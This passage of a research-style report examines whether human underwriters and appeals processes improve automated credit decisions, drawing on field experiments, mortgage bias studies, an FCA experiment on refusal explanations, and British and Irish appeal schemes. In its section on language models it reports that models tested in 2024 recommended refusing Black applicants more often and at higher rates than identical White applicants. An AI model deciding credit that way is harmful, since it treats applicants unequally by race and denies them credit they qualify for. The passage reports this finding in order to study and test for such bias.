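Some rules refer an application to a person only if it has two warning signs. HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* (2013), for example, required manual underwriting for loans with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. Such a rule refers fewer applications than one that requires either sign, but it still treats applicants with scores of 619 and 620 differently, even though their risk is almost the same.

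A fixed minimum credit score can also keep applicants from getting a better assessment. Until November 2025, borrowers generally needed a credit score of at least 620 from an outside company before Desktop Underwriter would assess their risk. In *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*, Fannie Mae said it was dropping the rule because the system has its own risk model, doesn't use those scores to assess risk and can set a minimum standard itself. National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* quotes a mortgage lender who expects a big impact on people with little credit history. But Fannie Mae's federal regulator said the change did not relax underwriting standards, so the change may affect which applicants qualify more than how many do.

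The FHA will accept new credit scoring models from January 2027 without changing its minimum scores. According to The Legal 500's *FHA Updates Credit Score Methodology To Accommodate FICO 10T And VantageScore 4.0* (2026), the same minimums will apply whichever model the lender uses, and if the lender submits scores from several models, the lowest counts. An applicant could therefore pass with one lender and fail with another because the second bought an additional score that was lower.

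A referral also helps the applicant only if the underwriter has the power to approve her. Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) sets no minimum score for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter, but generally requires at least 620 for a fixed-rate mortgage that an underwriter assesses by hand. Suppose the system refers an applicant with a score of 610. The underwriter may find a good explanation for her past arrears and be confident she will repay, but unless an exception applies, the lender can't sell the loan to Fannie Mae.

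## Whether human reviewers improve credit decisions

Letting an underwriter approve an applicant helps the applicant only if the underwriter decides better than the computer would have. Referral depends on the underwriters' judgment, because the hypothetical lender loses money on its reviews unless they capture at least 8.5% of the value of perfect information. Their judgment matters even more under a rule that a person must decide every refusal, because those applicants already look like worse risks.

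Underwriters can decide an application themselves from start to finish, correct a model's recommendation, or judge an appeal in which the applicant produces new facts. An underwriter who predicts defaults badly may still be very good at comparing a payslip with a form, so how well underwriters do one of these jobs is weak evidence of how well they do the others.

### Car loans decided by people and by a machine

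The most direct comparison of people with full automation comes from American car finance. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a lender that randomly assigned each application to either an automated system or a human underwriter. In a 2021 presentation of the research, Jansen and colleagues said the lender was among the ten largest in its market. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, and 140,000 of them became loans.

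The machine's loans earned the lender 2.7 percentage points more profit than the underwriters' loans, which earned 26.4%. The default rate on the machine's loans was also 1.6 points lower, which implies about 22%, compared with about 23.5% for the underwriters' loans. With default rates that high, many of the borrowers must have been poor risks.

Borrowers fared less well with automated decisions. Fewer of them defaulted than with human reviewers, but their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher on average. The comparison covers only the loans the lender made, so it can't show whether human reviewers or the automated system rejected more applicants who would have repaid.

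Incentives explain part of the gap. The underwriters were competing with other lenders, and their own lender imposed tougher terms on loans above 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win the business had a reason to favour risky borrowers just under that threshold. Three years later, the machine's loans just under the threshold had a default rate 8 percentage points (38%) lower than the underwriters'.

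The rest of the explanation weakens the case for sending doubtful cases to staff. According to the published abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex. In the 2021 figures, the machine's profit advantage was 1.8 points for most borrowers but 4.2 points for those with both a low credit score and high debts relative to income. Many of the hypothetical lender's referrals would resemble this second group.

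These underwriters did the whole job themselves, including setting the price, whereas a referral asks a person to improve on an estimate she can see. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines*, also asked whether the result carries over to other settings. One reason it might not is that a model learns from past borrowers and may perform badly when conditions change suddenly. Khoei's working paper *When Models Fail* finds that car lenders vary widely in how much they automate, and examines whether the performance of automated underwriting during the COVID-19 pandemic explains the variation.

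### Suppliers who could adjust the score

People may do better when they start from a model's answer. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The companies subscribed to a service that uses machine learning to score each customer and recommend a credit limit. The researchers gave a random half of them a slider to raise or lower the limit based on what they knew about the customer. The other half saw only the recommendation.

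The companies with the slider moved further from the recommended limits, as intended, but didn't lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more than in the other group.

Nearly all of the improvement came from private firms without social media accounts. For listed companies and private firms that used social media, the slider made no detectable difference to payment, apparently because the model already had the relevant information about them. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, payment got worse, perhaps because the companies used generous credit to win orders. Their orders rose by 68% more than those of the other group.

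Costello and colleagues acknowledge that two months is short and that they didn't register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board. The bigger difficulty for consumer credit is that a supplier may have dealt with a customer for years and learned things that no database holds. An underwriter usually knows only what is in an applicant's file, so she has to find out something new before she can add any information.

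### Loan officers who interview the applicant

A small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang fully automated its credit decisions in 2021. Regulators then capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. Its model began to refuse so many applicants that the business stopped growing, and in mid-2023 the company hired loan officers to make the final decision.

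*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines the loans one lender approved in 2024. The lender's model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application.

The officers' changes increased profit on 52% of loans but reduced it on average by about 0.5% of the sum lent, because the worst decisions lost far more than the best ones gained.

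That average doesn't show whether the officers were right to lend. For 61% of the loans, the model had recommended refusal but still suggested an amount and a rate, and Chen and colleagues count the profit those terms would have produced as the model's. If the company had followed the recommendation, it would have earned nothing from those borrowers. The comparison therefore mostly tests whether officers set better terms than the model, and differences in loan size account for most of the variation.

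The more useful part of the study uses officers' written comments to identify when they did well. Their contribution was higher by about 0.9% of the sum lent when they noted that the borrower's family would help with repayments, and by about 0.6% when they recorded an explanation for a lawsuit. For example, one officer established that a borrower with a pending court case was the one suing, whereas a model that counts lawsuits would treat him like a defendant.

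Officers did worse with borrowers who also owed money to other lenders, by about 1.4% of the sum lent. These cases are complicated, but the model already has most of the relevant figures. The result is consistent with the car loans, where people did worse than the model as the numbers became harder to weigh, and with the suppliers, who helped only where the model had little information.

Among applications with the same estimated risk, the hypothetical lender should therefore send staff the ones where they could uncover a missing or misleading fact. It should let the computer decide more of the applications where all the facts are available but some support approval and others support refusal.

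### Overriding the score at the right moment

A reviewer who finds something relevant still has to know when it justifies departing from the score. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on this in loan evaluation. Some evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation and others couldn't. Lu described the experiment in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

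Seeing the factors didn't make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made their disagreements more accurate. They were better at spotting cases in which the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm wrongly refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. Lu gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a lender can't tell from this account whether the gains would cover the cost of the reviews.

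A hypothetical example shows how frequent overrides can do harm. Suppose the computer makes 1,000 decisions, including 50 errors that a careful reader could detect. One reviewer overrides 40 decisions, 30 of them correctly. She leaves 20 of the original errors and adds 10 new ones, for a total of 30. Another reviewer overrides 200 decisions, 45 of them correctly. She leaves only 5 of the original errors but adds 155 new ones, for a total of 160, more than three times the original number.

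An underwriter who agrees with nearly every recommendation may be doing her job well. Overreliance means agreeing when the file shows that the score is wrong, so a lender can't detect it by counting overrides.

More information helps only if reviewers can make sense of it. In a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (2025, *1 + 1 > 2?*) found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias.

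### Friends, targets and tired reviewers

The Zhejiang officers had reasons to approve loans other than the applicant's merits. Their bonuses depended on how many loans they approved, and the company displayed each officer's progress to all the others on a large screen. Officers' contribution to profit dropped by about 0.7% of the sum lent when they were behind their colleagues, and by about 1% when the borrower came from their home town.

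Tiredness mattered less. Officers contributed about 0.2% less during the busiest hours of the day and 0.4% less in the half hour before dinner. These are associations in one company's records, and applications that arrive late in the day may differ from the rest. Still, the previous section's system for taking hard cases away from tired experts may address a problem smaller than the bonus scheme.

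In July 2024 the company began to evaluate officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the number of their loans from the past year that had defaulted. After that, home-town ties no longer had a clear effect, and what officers learned about borrowers counted for more. But pressure from colleagues' progress still harmed their decisions, and complicated cases and fatigue harmed them more than before, possibly because officers were trying to think harder about each loan.

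The new scheme has a drawback for applicants because it counts a default against the underwriter who approved the loan but doesn't record the good customers she refuses. Unless the hypothetical lender also rewarded underwriters for justified approvals, they would learn to refuse applicants whenever they were unsure.

### Human decisions and race in American mortgages

Reviewers can also treat similar applicants differently. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) compares lenders' decisions with the recommendations of automated systems such as Desktop Underwriter. An earlier version of the paper covers almost 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019.

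Lenders refused 10% of applicants, the systems declined to recommend 6%, and the two disagreed in 9% of cases. So out of every 100 applicants, lenders refused six or seven whom the systems had recommended and approved two or three whom they hadn't. Some applicants couldn't prove their income, some houses turned out to be worth less than expected, and many lenders had stricter rules than the systems, so much of the disagreement had nothing to do with an underwriter's opinion.

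Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. Most of that difference was already present in the recommendations of the automated systems, which are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. The systems declined to recommend 14% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants. After the researchers accounted for the system's recommendation, credit score, income, debts and other details, Black applicants were still 2 percentage points more likely to be refused than White applicants. The gap was about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A study of lending in the early 1990s found a gap of around 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

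Lenders were more likely to refuse an applicant the system had recommended if the applicant was a minority, and more likely to approve one it hadn't recommended if the applicant was White.

The 2-point gap doesn't prove that underwriters were biased. Even the automated systems were 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than White applicants who looked the same in the researchers' data, so the data must have left out some things that affect risk, such as savings. The lenders that were strictest with White applicants also had the largest unexplained gaps, and their loans tended to perform better. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the 2-point gap overstates the effect of unequal treatment, though they can't say by how much.

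Other research attributes unequal treatment more directly to loan officers. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* reports that lenders who met applicants in person rejected minorities about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that the published study behind this comparison didn't account for credit scores. In their own data, the unexplained gap for Black applicants was almost 2 points larger at online lenders than elsewhere, which suggests that removing the face-to-face meeting doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

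A lender that lets staff override its score should compare the overrides they grant to similar applicants from different groups. It would need to compare approvals and refusals separately, because an underwriter can favour one group without refusing anyone in another.

### Laboratory tests and false reassurance

Experiments outside banks can isolate how people use a score, because the researchers know the right answer to every case. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of research on combining people and computers, describes three standards that Green and colleagues proposed for such work: people should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it, correctly judge its reliability and their own, and use it without bias by race or gender.

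The standard for accuracy is too low for a lender. Suppose underwriters judge 70% of applicants correctly on their own and 75% with a score, but the score alone is correct for 78%. The underwriters meet the standard, but the lender would make better decisions using the score alone. The standard for reliability is closer to what a lender needs, since it requires underwriters to know when to trust the score.

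Green also wrote about the flaws of government policies that require people to supervise algorithms, in a 2021 paper listed in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments. One possible flaw is that an ineffective review can make a bad system look sound. For example, if an underwriter had signed each of the 300 monthly refusals caused by the weekly-wage fault, a supervisor would have had less reason to ask about the software.

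That is a reason to test reviewers before relying on them, but the suppliers with the slider are evidence that reviewers don't always fail.

### Reviewing an appeal

No reviewer in the field studies above reconsidered a refusal because the applicant had disputed it and sent in new evidence. The Zhejiang interviews come closest, since the officers learned information the model didn't have, but the interviews took place before the decision and the applicants hadn't identified an error.

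Human reviewers will probably do better when an appeal corrects a process error, such as the nurse's mistyped income. Fixing the error doesn't require the underwriter to predict anything, so a poor record at forecasting defaults would hardly matter.

Appeals that depend on judgment are harder to decide. An applicant may say that her past arrears came from a divorce and won't happen again. The underwriter can confirm the divorce but still has to estimate how much it changes the risk, and so faces the same difficulties that the car-loan underwriters had with complicated cases.

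### Language models as reviewers and assistants

Lenders could also give some of this work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can read both an applicant's letter and her figures. Lehigh University researchers tested several leading commercial models on loan applications. According to *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024), the models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical White applicants. The researchers thought a simple remedy might reduce this disparity.

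Newer models have replaced those of 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how a current model would behave, but the method is still useful. A lender can give a model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race, or in a detail associated with it, and count how often the recommendations differ. The lender can run thousands of pairs overnight, far more than an underwriter could review in that time.

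The Zhejiang company, unlike the Lehigh researchers, used language models to assist people. The models were part of the system that analysed applications and wrote a report for the loan officer. Chen and colleagues measured the system as a whole, so their results don't show whether the language models improved the officers' decisions.

An assistant of this kind could help by finding the two documents in a long file that contradict each other. It could also do harm if its summary leaves out, for example, an employer's letter about the end of parental leave. The underwriter would then miss the one fact that would have justified her review, and she would have no reason to suspect the omission. She should be able to open the original documents, and the lender should check some summaries against them.

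A language model that replaced the reviewer would also need to ask the applicant questions, and somebody would have to decide what it may do with the answers.

### What a useful review requires

The field studies support some of the usual requirements for a meaningful review better than others.

| Requirement | Evidence from lending | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Information the score lacks | Suppliers reduced late payment; Zhejiang officers did better when they learned about family support or lawsuits | Good, though mostly from business credit |
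| An explanation of the score | Evaluators who saw one corrected the algorithm more accurately | Good: two field experiments |
| Authority to change the result | Suppliers who could adjust the limit did better than those who couldn't | Fair: one experiment over two months |
| Incentives that don't favour volume | Competition and approval targets went with worse loans | Fair: nobody assigned the incentives at random |
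| Time | Officers did slightly worse when busy or tired | Indirect: nobody varied the time per file |
| Training | Officers did worse in industries they knew less well | Indirect: it concerns experience |
| Recorded reasons | Longer comments went with higher profit | Weak: officers may write more because they know more |
| Tests with planted errors | None in these studies | Reasoning only |

The lack of evidence on review time matters because time determines the cost. If half a day's work costs €150, the hypothetical lender's €30 pays for about 48 minutes. A half-hour conversation like those in Zhejiang would leave the underwriter 18 minutes to read the file, check documents and write down her reasons. That may be enough for a personal loan, but none of these studies compared 48-minute reviews with shorter or longer ones.

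The argument for planted errors is strong even without trials, because they help distinguish a good score from an inattentive reviewer when the rate of agreement is high. The lender mixes invented applications into an underwriter's work and puts a known mistake in some of them, such as a payslip that contradicts the recorded income. It needs to leave the others free of mistakes, or it will reward people who object to everything.

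Suppose an underwriter finds 16 of 20 planted mistakes. Someone who normally misses half of them would find 16 or more less than 1% of the time, so the lender can be fairly confident that she is reading the files. But the lender can't rank her against a colleague who found 18, because her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

Reviewing 1,500 referrals a month at 48 minutes each takes about eight underwriters. Testing each underwriter with 20 planted mistakes a month would cost €4,800, more than half of what the lender earns from its referrals, which is at most €8,000. Spreading the same test over three months would cost €1,600 a month.

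Planting mistakes in files tests whether an underwriter notices errors, but not whether she predicts repayment better than the score. To test that, the lender could copy the car-loan experiment, letting the computer decide a random half of the referrals and underwriters decide the rest. It would then compare the profit per application in the two groups, counting each refusal as zero. Selective labels don't bias this comparison, because the lender knows it earned nothing from each refusal. But the lender still can't tell which refused applicants in either group would have repaid.

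Even this has limits for a medium-sized lender. If underwriters add €32 to the value of an average referral, the lender would need about 3,500 applications in each group, or four to five months of referrals, for a good chance of detecting any benefit. It would then have to wait for the loans to be repaid or to default. To establish that the benefit exceeds the €30 cost, it would need hundreds of thousands of applications in each group, so it will probably never know whether reviewing the average referral makes a profit.

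## Whether appeals correct wrongful refusals

Even an excellent underwriter can correct only the refusals that applicants appeal. An applicant has to find out why the lender refused her, recognise that the reason is wrong, and appeal. Her appeal then has to reach someone who has the power to change the decision and agrees with her.

Suppose the hypothetical lender makes 100 wrongful refusals in which the applicant could prove the mistake, as the nurse could with her payslip. If half of these applicants notice the mistake, a fifth of those appeal, and reviewers uphold half of the appeals, the lender corrects five of the 100 refusals.

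The shares multiply, so the smallest one offers the most room for improvement. The lender would correct ten refusals if reviewers upheld all ten appeals, but 25 if everyone who noticed a mistake appealed and reviewers upheld the same share as now.

This calculation leaves out many wrongful refusals. If a lender used accurate and complete data to refuse an applicant who would have repaid, the applicant has no correction or missing information to send to a reviewer. Only a more accurate score or a different cut-off would help.

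### Spotting the mistake

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested how well people notice mistakes in credit decisions. They recruited 8,860 British adults online and gave them all the same five invented credit card applications. Participants imagined that they were the applicant and accepted or challenged each decision. One approval and one refusal were correct. The other three decisions were wrongful refusals:

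- The algorithm used a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have.
- It relied entirely on the applicant's debt collection record and ignored an income of £180,000 and a low use of existing credit.
- It failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random. The "data-centric" explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants, but didn't show which data the algorithm had used. The other three listed only the data it had used and how much each item mattered. The table shows the share of participants who challenged each wrongful refusal, and the share who felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision.

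| Explanation | Wrong data | Reliance on one fact | Relevant facts ignored | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Data used and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| The same, with sources and averages | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same again, with the decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

Nearly everyone spotted the false debt, because they could compare the notice with the applicant's profile. The other two mistakes were harder to spot, and information about the algorithm's reasoning made people worse at spotting them. Adding the decision rule alone cut the share of people who objected to the reliance on a single fact from 71% to 59%.

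Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. According to *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the rule for the successful applicant accepted anyone with no debt collection accounts and no late payments in the past 24 months. A reader can confirm in seconds that the algorithm applied such a rule correctly.

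Another, simpler cause may be that an explanation listing only the data used omits the income the algorithm ignored, so the reader has to go back to the profile to notice that it is missing. A notice that listed all the data and marked the items that counted might help with both kinds of mistake, but no group in this experiment saw one.

These differences affect how many wrongful refusals are corrected. When a fifth of those who notice appeal and half of the appeals succeed, a 92% chance of noticing leads to about nine corrections per 100 wrongful refusals, a 51% chance to about five, and a 31% chance to about three.

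Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how well they did. The people who saw only the list of data judged correctly most often, 82% of the time overall, but felt the least confident. Only 62% of them thought the information was sufficient, compared with 74% to 78% in the other groups. A lender that asked customers which refusal letter they preferred could easily choose one of the less useful ones.

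Real applicants would probably notice fewer mistakes than these participants did. The researchers had warned participants that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for each correct answer. Challenging a decision took no paperwork and carried no risk of embarrassment. Every participant also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much any of the four explanations helps compared with a bare refusal.

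Two of the three mistakes are also debatable. Belton and colleagues counted a decision as wrong when it disagreed with their own simplified prediction of missed payments. They may therefore have marked someone wrong for a reasonable judgment about lending, such as accepting the refusal of a high earner with a debt in collection.

Around 94% of participants accepted the correct refusal, whichever explanation they saw. This should reassure lenders who fear receiving many hopeless appeals. But participants lost money by challenging the refusal, whereas a real applicant may have nothing to lose by appealing.

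### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she scored below the cut-off or didn't meet its internal standards.

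The required reasons can still be short. The official commentary on the regulation says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against her. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that hers was too short.

Such a notice might give the nurse's reason for refusal as insufficient income for the amount requested. Someone who earns €2,900 a month and wants a modest loan would find that odd and might phone the lender. But the notice doesn't have to include the recorded income of €290, which would have made the error obvious.

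If a credit report contributed to the refusal, a separate American law requires the lender to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. This helps her find a mistake in the bureau's records, but not one the lender made. Neither law requires the lender to reconsider its decision.

An adverse-action notice most resembles the FCA experiment's explanations of the data used, because it names the factors that counted and leaves out those the lender ignored. If the experiment is a fair guide, the notices should work better for people with wrong data on file than for people whose score omitted the most important fact about them.

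### The British banks' appeals process

Most evidence on what happens after people notice a mistake comes from lending to small businesses. In April 2011 the large British banks introduced a formal appeals process for businesses with a group turnover of up to £25 million. Nicholson (2014), in *Loosening the purse strings*, interviewed Russel Griggs, the independent reviewer who oversaw the process. Each bank ran its own appeals team, usually made up of senior underwriters, and Griggs insisted that the team be completely separate from whoever had made the original decision. Businesses had 30 days to appeal a refusal or the conditions of an offer, but they generally could not contest the interest rate.

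Few refused applicants appealed. RBS's *Bank lending returns to normal says independent appeals reviewer* (2013) reports that the banks declined 102,900 of the 735,000 applications they received in the year to March 2013. They received 3,311 appeals, about 3% of the refusals. In a survey that spring, only 13% of small businesses knew the appeals process existed. The assumption that 5% of the hypothetical lender's refused applicants appeal looks slightly high by comparison.

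By February 2014 the scheme had handled around 8,000 appeals. Almost 40% succeeded, releasing £40 million of lending, or about £12,500 per successful appeal. City A.M.'s *Small firms win appeals* cites a lower rate from Griggs's third annual report, in which a third of 3,518 appellants received credit.

If 40% of the appeals in the year to March 2013 succeeded, the banks reversed about 1,300 refusals, or 1.3 in every 100. The appeals teams were willing to change decisions, so the total was low because few people appealed.

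Griggs told Nicholson that more than 90% of successful appeals succeeded because the business supplied better information. Similarly, the field experiments on reviewers found that people improved on a model mainly when they had information it lacked. Griggs's figure also means that a successful appeal rarely proved that the first underwriter had misread the file. Some banks responded by waiting for more information before deciding, which helps businesses that would never have appealed.

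His team checked every appeal in the first year and a sample in later years, and by 2014 had found no decision it disagreed with. The banks may have judged the appeals it checked well, or the checks may have been lenient. Prosser (2014) was much more critical in *The banks are still not following their own guidelines for lending*. Writing that September about a quarterly report from Griggs, Prosser concluded that banks were still making thousands of poor decisions about small firms.

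Banks still use similar terms. Lloyds Bank's *Lending appeals* allows 30 days and sets a target of dealing with 90% of appeals within 15 days of receipt. Lombard's *Appeal a decision* promises a response within 30 days from a team that is independent of the original decision and may telephone the applicant.

A 30-day limit for appeals is reasonable for a business that already knows why it was refused credit. It is harsher for an applicant who has to request an explanation first. Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to answer someone who asks what data it holds on her and how it used them. If the lender takes the full month, the applicant's time to appeal runs out just as she learns what to dispute.

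### Ireland's Credit Review

In 2010, Ireland's finance minister set up Credit Review, a reviewer outside the banks. It examines refusals and reductions of credit of up to €3 million for small and medium-sized businesses and farms. gov.ie's *Minister Donohoe welcomes Credit Review's Market Commentary Report* explains that Credit Review can recommend a loan but can't order one.

Most cases reach Credit Review after the bank has rejected an appeal. O'Donoghue reports in *Bank of Ireland almost always sticks to its guns after knocking back business loans* that Bank of Ireland upheld 130 of 761 internal appeals between 2010 and 2015, or 17%. Its main rival, AIB, upheld 366 of just over 1,200, or about 30%. Just over a third of the businesses that lost their appeals went on to Credit Review.

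Credit Review sided with the borrower in 167 of 305 concluded cases, or 55%, according to figures given to the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2014). The banks then reversed their decision in 160 of the 167. In the other seven, the obstacle was mainly something other than whether the loan was viable. By the end of 2024, according to gov.ie, Credit Review had concluded 1,014 cases and upheld the borrower's appeal in 597, or 59%. Some of those 597 borrowers received only a promise to look again if the business met agreed targets, so a successful appeal did not always secure a loan.

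Banks may comply less often than the early figures suggest. Irish Farmers Journal's *The Credit Review Office* reports that they accept about four in five recommended approvals, which is still a large majority given that the recommendations are not binding.

The same article describes a farmer with generally healthy accounts whose direct debits kept bouncing because regular transfers from another business account arrived a little too late. Once the farmer made the transfers earlier, the bank granted an overdraft. The bank's data had been accurate, and its first refusal may have been reasonable. The farmer benefited from learning what to change, which an automated refusal with a vague reason wouldn't have explained.

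According to gov.ie, Credit Review found that explanations of refusals can be generic, and that automation has cut borrowers off from advisers who used to help them prepare applications. It suggests that banks could use a standard information document like the one insurers provide.

It has received only 1,425 applications since 2010, fewer than 100 a year. Its spokeswoman told O'Donoghue that it had expected far more once banks began to mention it in their refusal letters, but the number hardly changed. She thought many businesses stopped reading after the first line of the letter.

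Recent surveys give only a rough idea of how many businesses know that they can appeal. The *Quarterly Bank Watch Report Q2'25* (2025), by the Irish trade body ISME, found that 41% of respondents knew about the banks' appeals procedures. ISME's *Q4 2025 Bank Watch Report* (2026) put the figure at 64% in the third quarter and 29% in the fourth. Awareness is unlikely to have changed that quickly, so the samples were probably small.

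### The new Irish law

Credit Review now has its own law. McCann FitzGerald's *Credit Review Act 2026 Commenced* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the new service began on 1 July 2026 and covers credit between €1,000 and €3 million. Borrowers pay a fee and lenders pay a levy.

The Oireachtas' *Credit Review Act 2026* (2026) lets an applicant seek a review in two cases where she would otherwise have no refusal to appeal. She can do so if the bank offers terms so onerous that she reasonably considers them a refusal, or if 15 working days pass without either a decision or a notice of when to expect one.

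She then has 30 days to apply. The service can extend this by up to ten days for good reason, and may turn her away if she hasn't first used the bank's own appeals procedure. When reviewing the refusal, it must consider whether the business could meet its repayments. If it recommends a loan, the bank has five working days to accept or give its reasons for declining, and the borrower receives a copy.

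Having to give reasons makes it embarrassing for a bank to reject a good case, but the bank can still refuse a bad one. However, consumers can't use the service, and it covers only banks unless the finance minister extends it to other lenders. Non-bank lenders provided an estimated 34% of new credit to small and medium-sized Irish businesses in 2023.

### What an overturn rate can't measure

Applicants choose whether to appeal, and those with a strong case have more reason to do so. The figures of 40% for British banks and 59% for Irish banks therefore don't show how often the banks wrongly refused small businesses overall.

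Suppose 100 of the hypothetical lender's 2,500 automated refusals ignored a relevant fact and the other 2,400 were sound. If the FCA experiment's percentages applied, so that 51% of the first group and 6% of the second appealed, the lender would receive 51 justified appeals and 144 unjustified ones. An underwriter who judged every appeal perfectly would overturn 26% of them, although only 4% of all refusals were wrong.

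The bias can also run in the opposite direction. An applicant who reads poorly or has no accountant may be more likely to make a mistake on the form and less likely to contest the result. If many such applicants do not appeal, unappealed refusals could contain more errors than appealed ones.

Without evidence about people who didn't appeal, we can't tell from the British figures how often banks wrongly refused credit. The error rate in the year to March 2013 could be anywhere from 1.3%, if none of the 99,589 refusals without an appeal deserved to be overturned, to 98%, if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but the overturn rate isn't enough to rule them out.

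To narrow the range, Griggs's team read some files of businesses that hadn't appealed, and he concluded that at most a tiny percentage of them could have won an appeal. This is useful evidence against a huge number of undetected wrongful refusals. But he also attributed over 90% of successful appeals to better information from the business, and information a business never sent isn't in its file. His team would have had to ask the businesses for it to find out who would have won.

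Comparing banks presents the same problem. AIB upheld almost twice as large a share of its internal appeals as Bank of Ireland did. Bank of Ireland may have been more reluctant to reverse its refusals, or it may have made better initial decisions and so received weaker appeals. If it had been much more reluctant, Credit Review should have found a much larger share of good cases among the customers whose appeals it rejected than among AIB's. By early 2014, Credit Review had sided with 57% of Bank of Ireland's customers and 53% of AIB's, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 150 cases from each bank.

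### Corrections, ombudsmen and courts

An appeal to the lender is only one possible remedy, and the others change different things.

| Route | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of data | The record at the lender or credit bureau | Doesn't reopen the refusal |
| Appeal to the lender | The decision and often its terms | The reviewer works for the lender and applies its policies |
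| Outside review, as in Ireland | The lender's mind, through a recommendation | The lender can decline |
| Ombudsman | Compensation or other redress from the firm at fault | It may be impossible to prove what the error cost |
| Court | The lender's legal duties, for all applicants | It is slow and expensive |

Someone with a false entry on her credit record should have it corrected, because every lender that buys the report may otherwise repeat the mistake. Correcting the record doesn't reverse an earlier refusal, so she also has to take the proof to the lender that refused her.

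In the British Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN 4510493*, a company had told a Mrs M in a May 2022 letter that certain negative entries should come off her credit record around June. A mortgage lender refused her at the preliminary stage, and she wanted the company to compensate her for missing a cheaper mortgage. The ombudsman declined because nothing proved that she would have got the mortgage even with a preliminary approval. The ombudsman also saw no sign that she had used the company's letter to limit her loss, although the lender offered an appeals process.

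Any applicant seeking compensation may have to prove what the lender would have decided on different facts, which often depends on rules she has never seen. Having the lender rerun the application with the right data, as the underwriter did for the nurse, is far easier than reconstructing the decision a year later.

A court ruling can help other people more than it helps the applicant who sues. OQ's Schufa case took years, but the ruling applies to lenders across the EU. Someone who is refused a car loan benefits more from an internal appeal that takes 15 days than from a ruling like that.

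### Building a better appeal

The evidence best supports inviting applicants to provide new information. Most successful British appeals depended on it, and asking takes little effort. A lender can also ask before it refuses. A message such as "You told us that your monthly income is €290; is this right?" would have saved the nurse an appeal.

The refusal letter should show the figures the lender used. The FCA experiment's results suggest that it should also list relevant data the lender held but ignored, without overwhelming the applicant with details of the scoring rule. The full list of data, with the items used marked, is a promising format, but a lender should test it before sending it to thousands of people. The lender can plant mistakes in mock letters, give each version to a few hundred volunteers and count how many mistakes they find, rather than only asking whether they liked the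 letter.

Irish experience suggests that mentioning appeals at the end of a refusal letter achieves little. The reason for the refusal and the right to appeal belong at the top, next to a link or telephone number. The deadline for appealing should run from the day the applicant receives a usable explanation. Nobody in these schemes tested either change, so a lender would have to try them on a random half of its letters to learn how much they help.

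Appeals also differ in how much work they need. If a corrected application has a default risk of 6%, the lender earns an average of €196 from approving it. If 40% of appeals succeed, the average appeal brings in €78. That covers a €30 payslip check but not a half-day review, which costs €150. The lender can therefore handle simple data corrections quickly and keep long reviews for disputes that need judgment. It would still lose an average of €72 on each long review, which is another reason to give applicants a legal right to one.

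Whoever decides the appeal should be independent of the first decision. The British scheme required this, and its appeals teams regularly reversed their colleagues' decisions, though the scheme had no comparison group without that independence. The Irish results are stronger evidence for adding an outside reviewer, because Credit Review sided with more than half of the borrowers whose cases it concluded, most of whom had already lost at their bank. An outside reviewer also needs some way to make the bank consider its recommendations. Requiring the bank to explain any recommendation it rejects is a modest duty that banks can accept.

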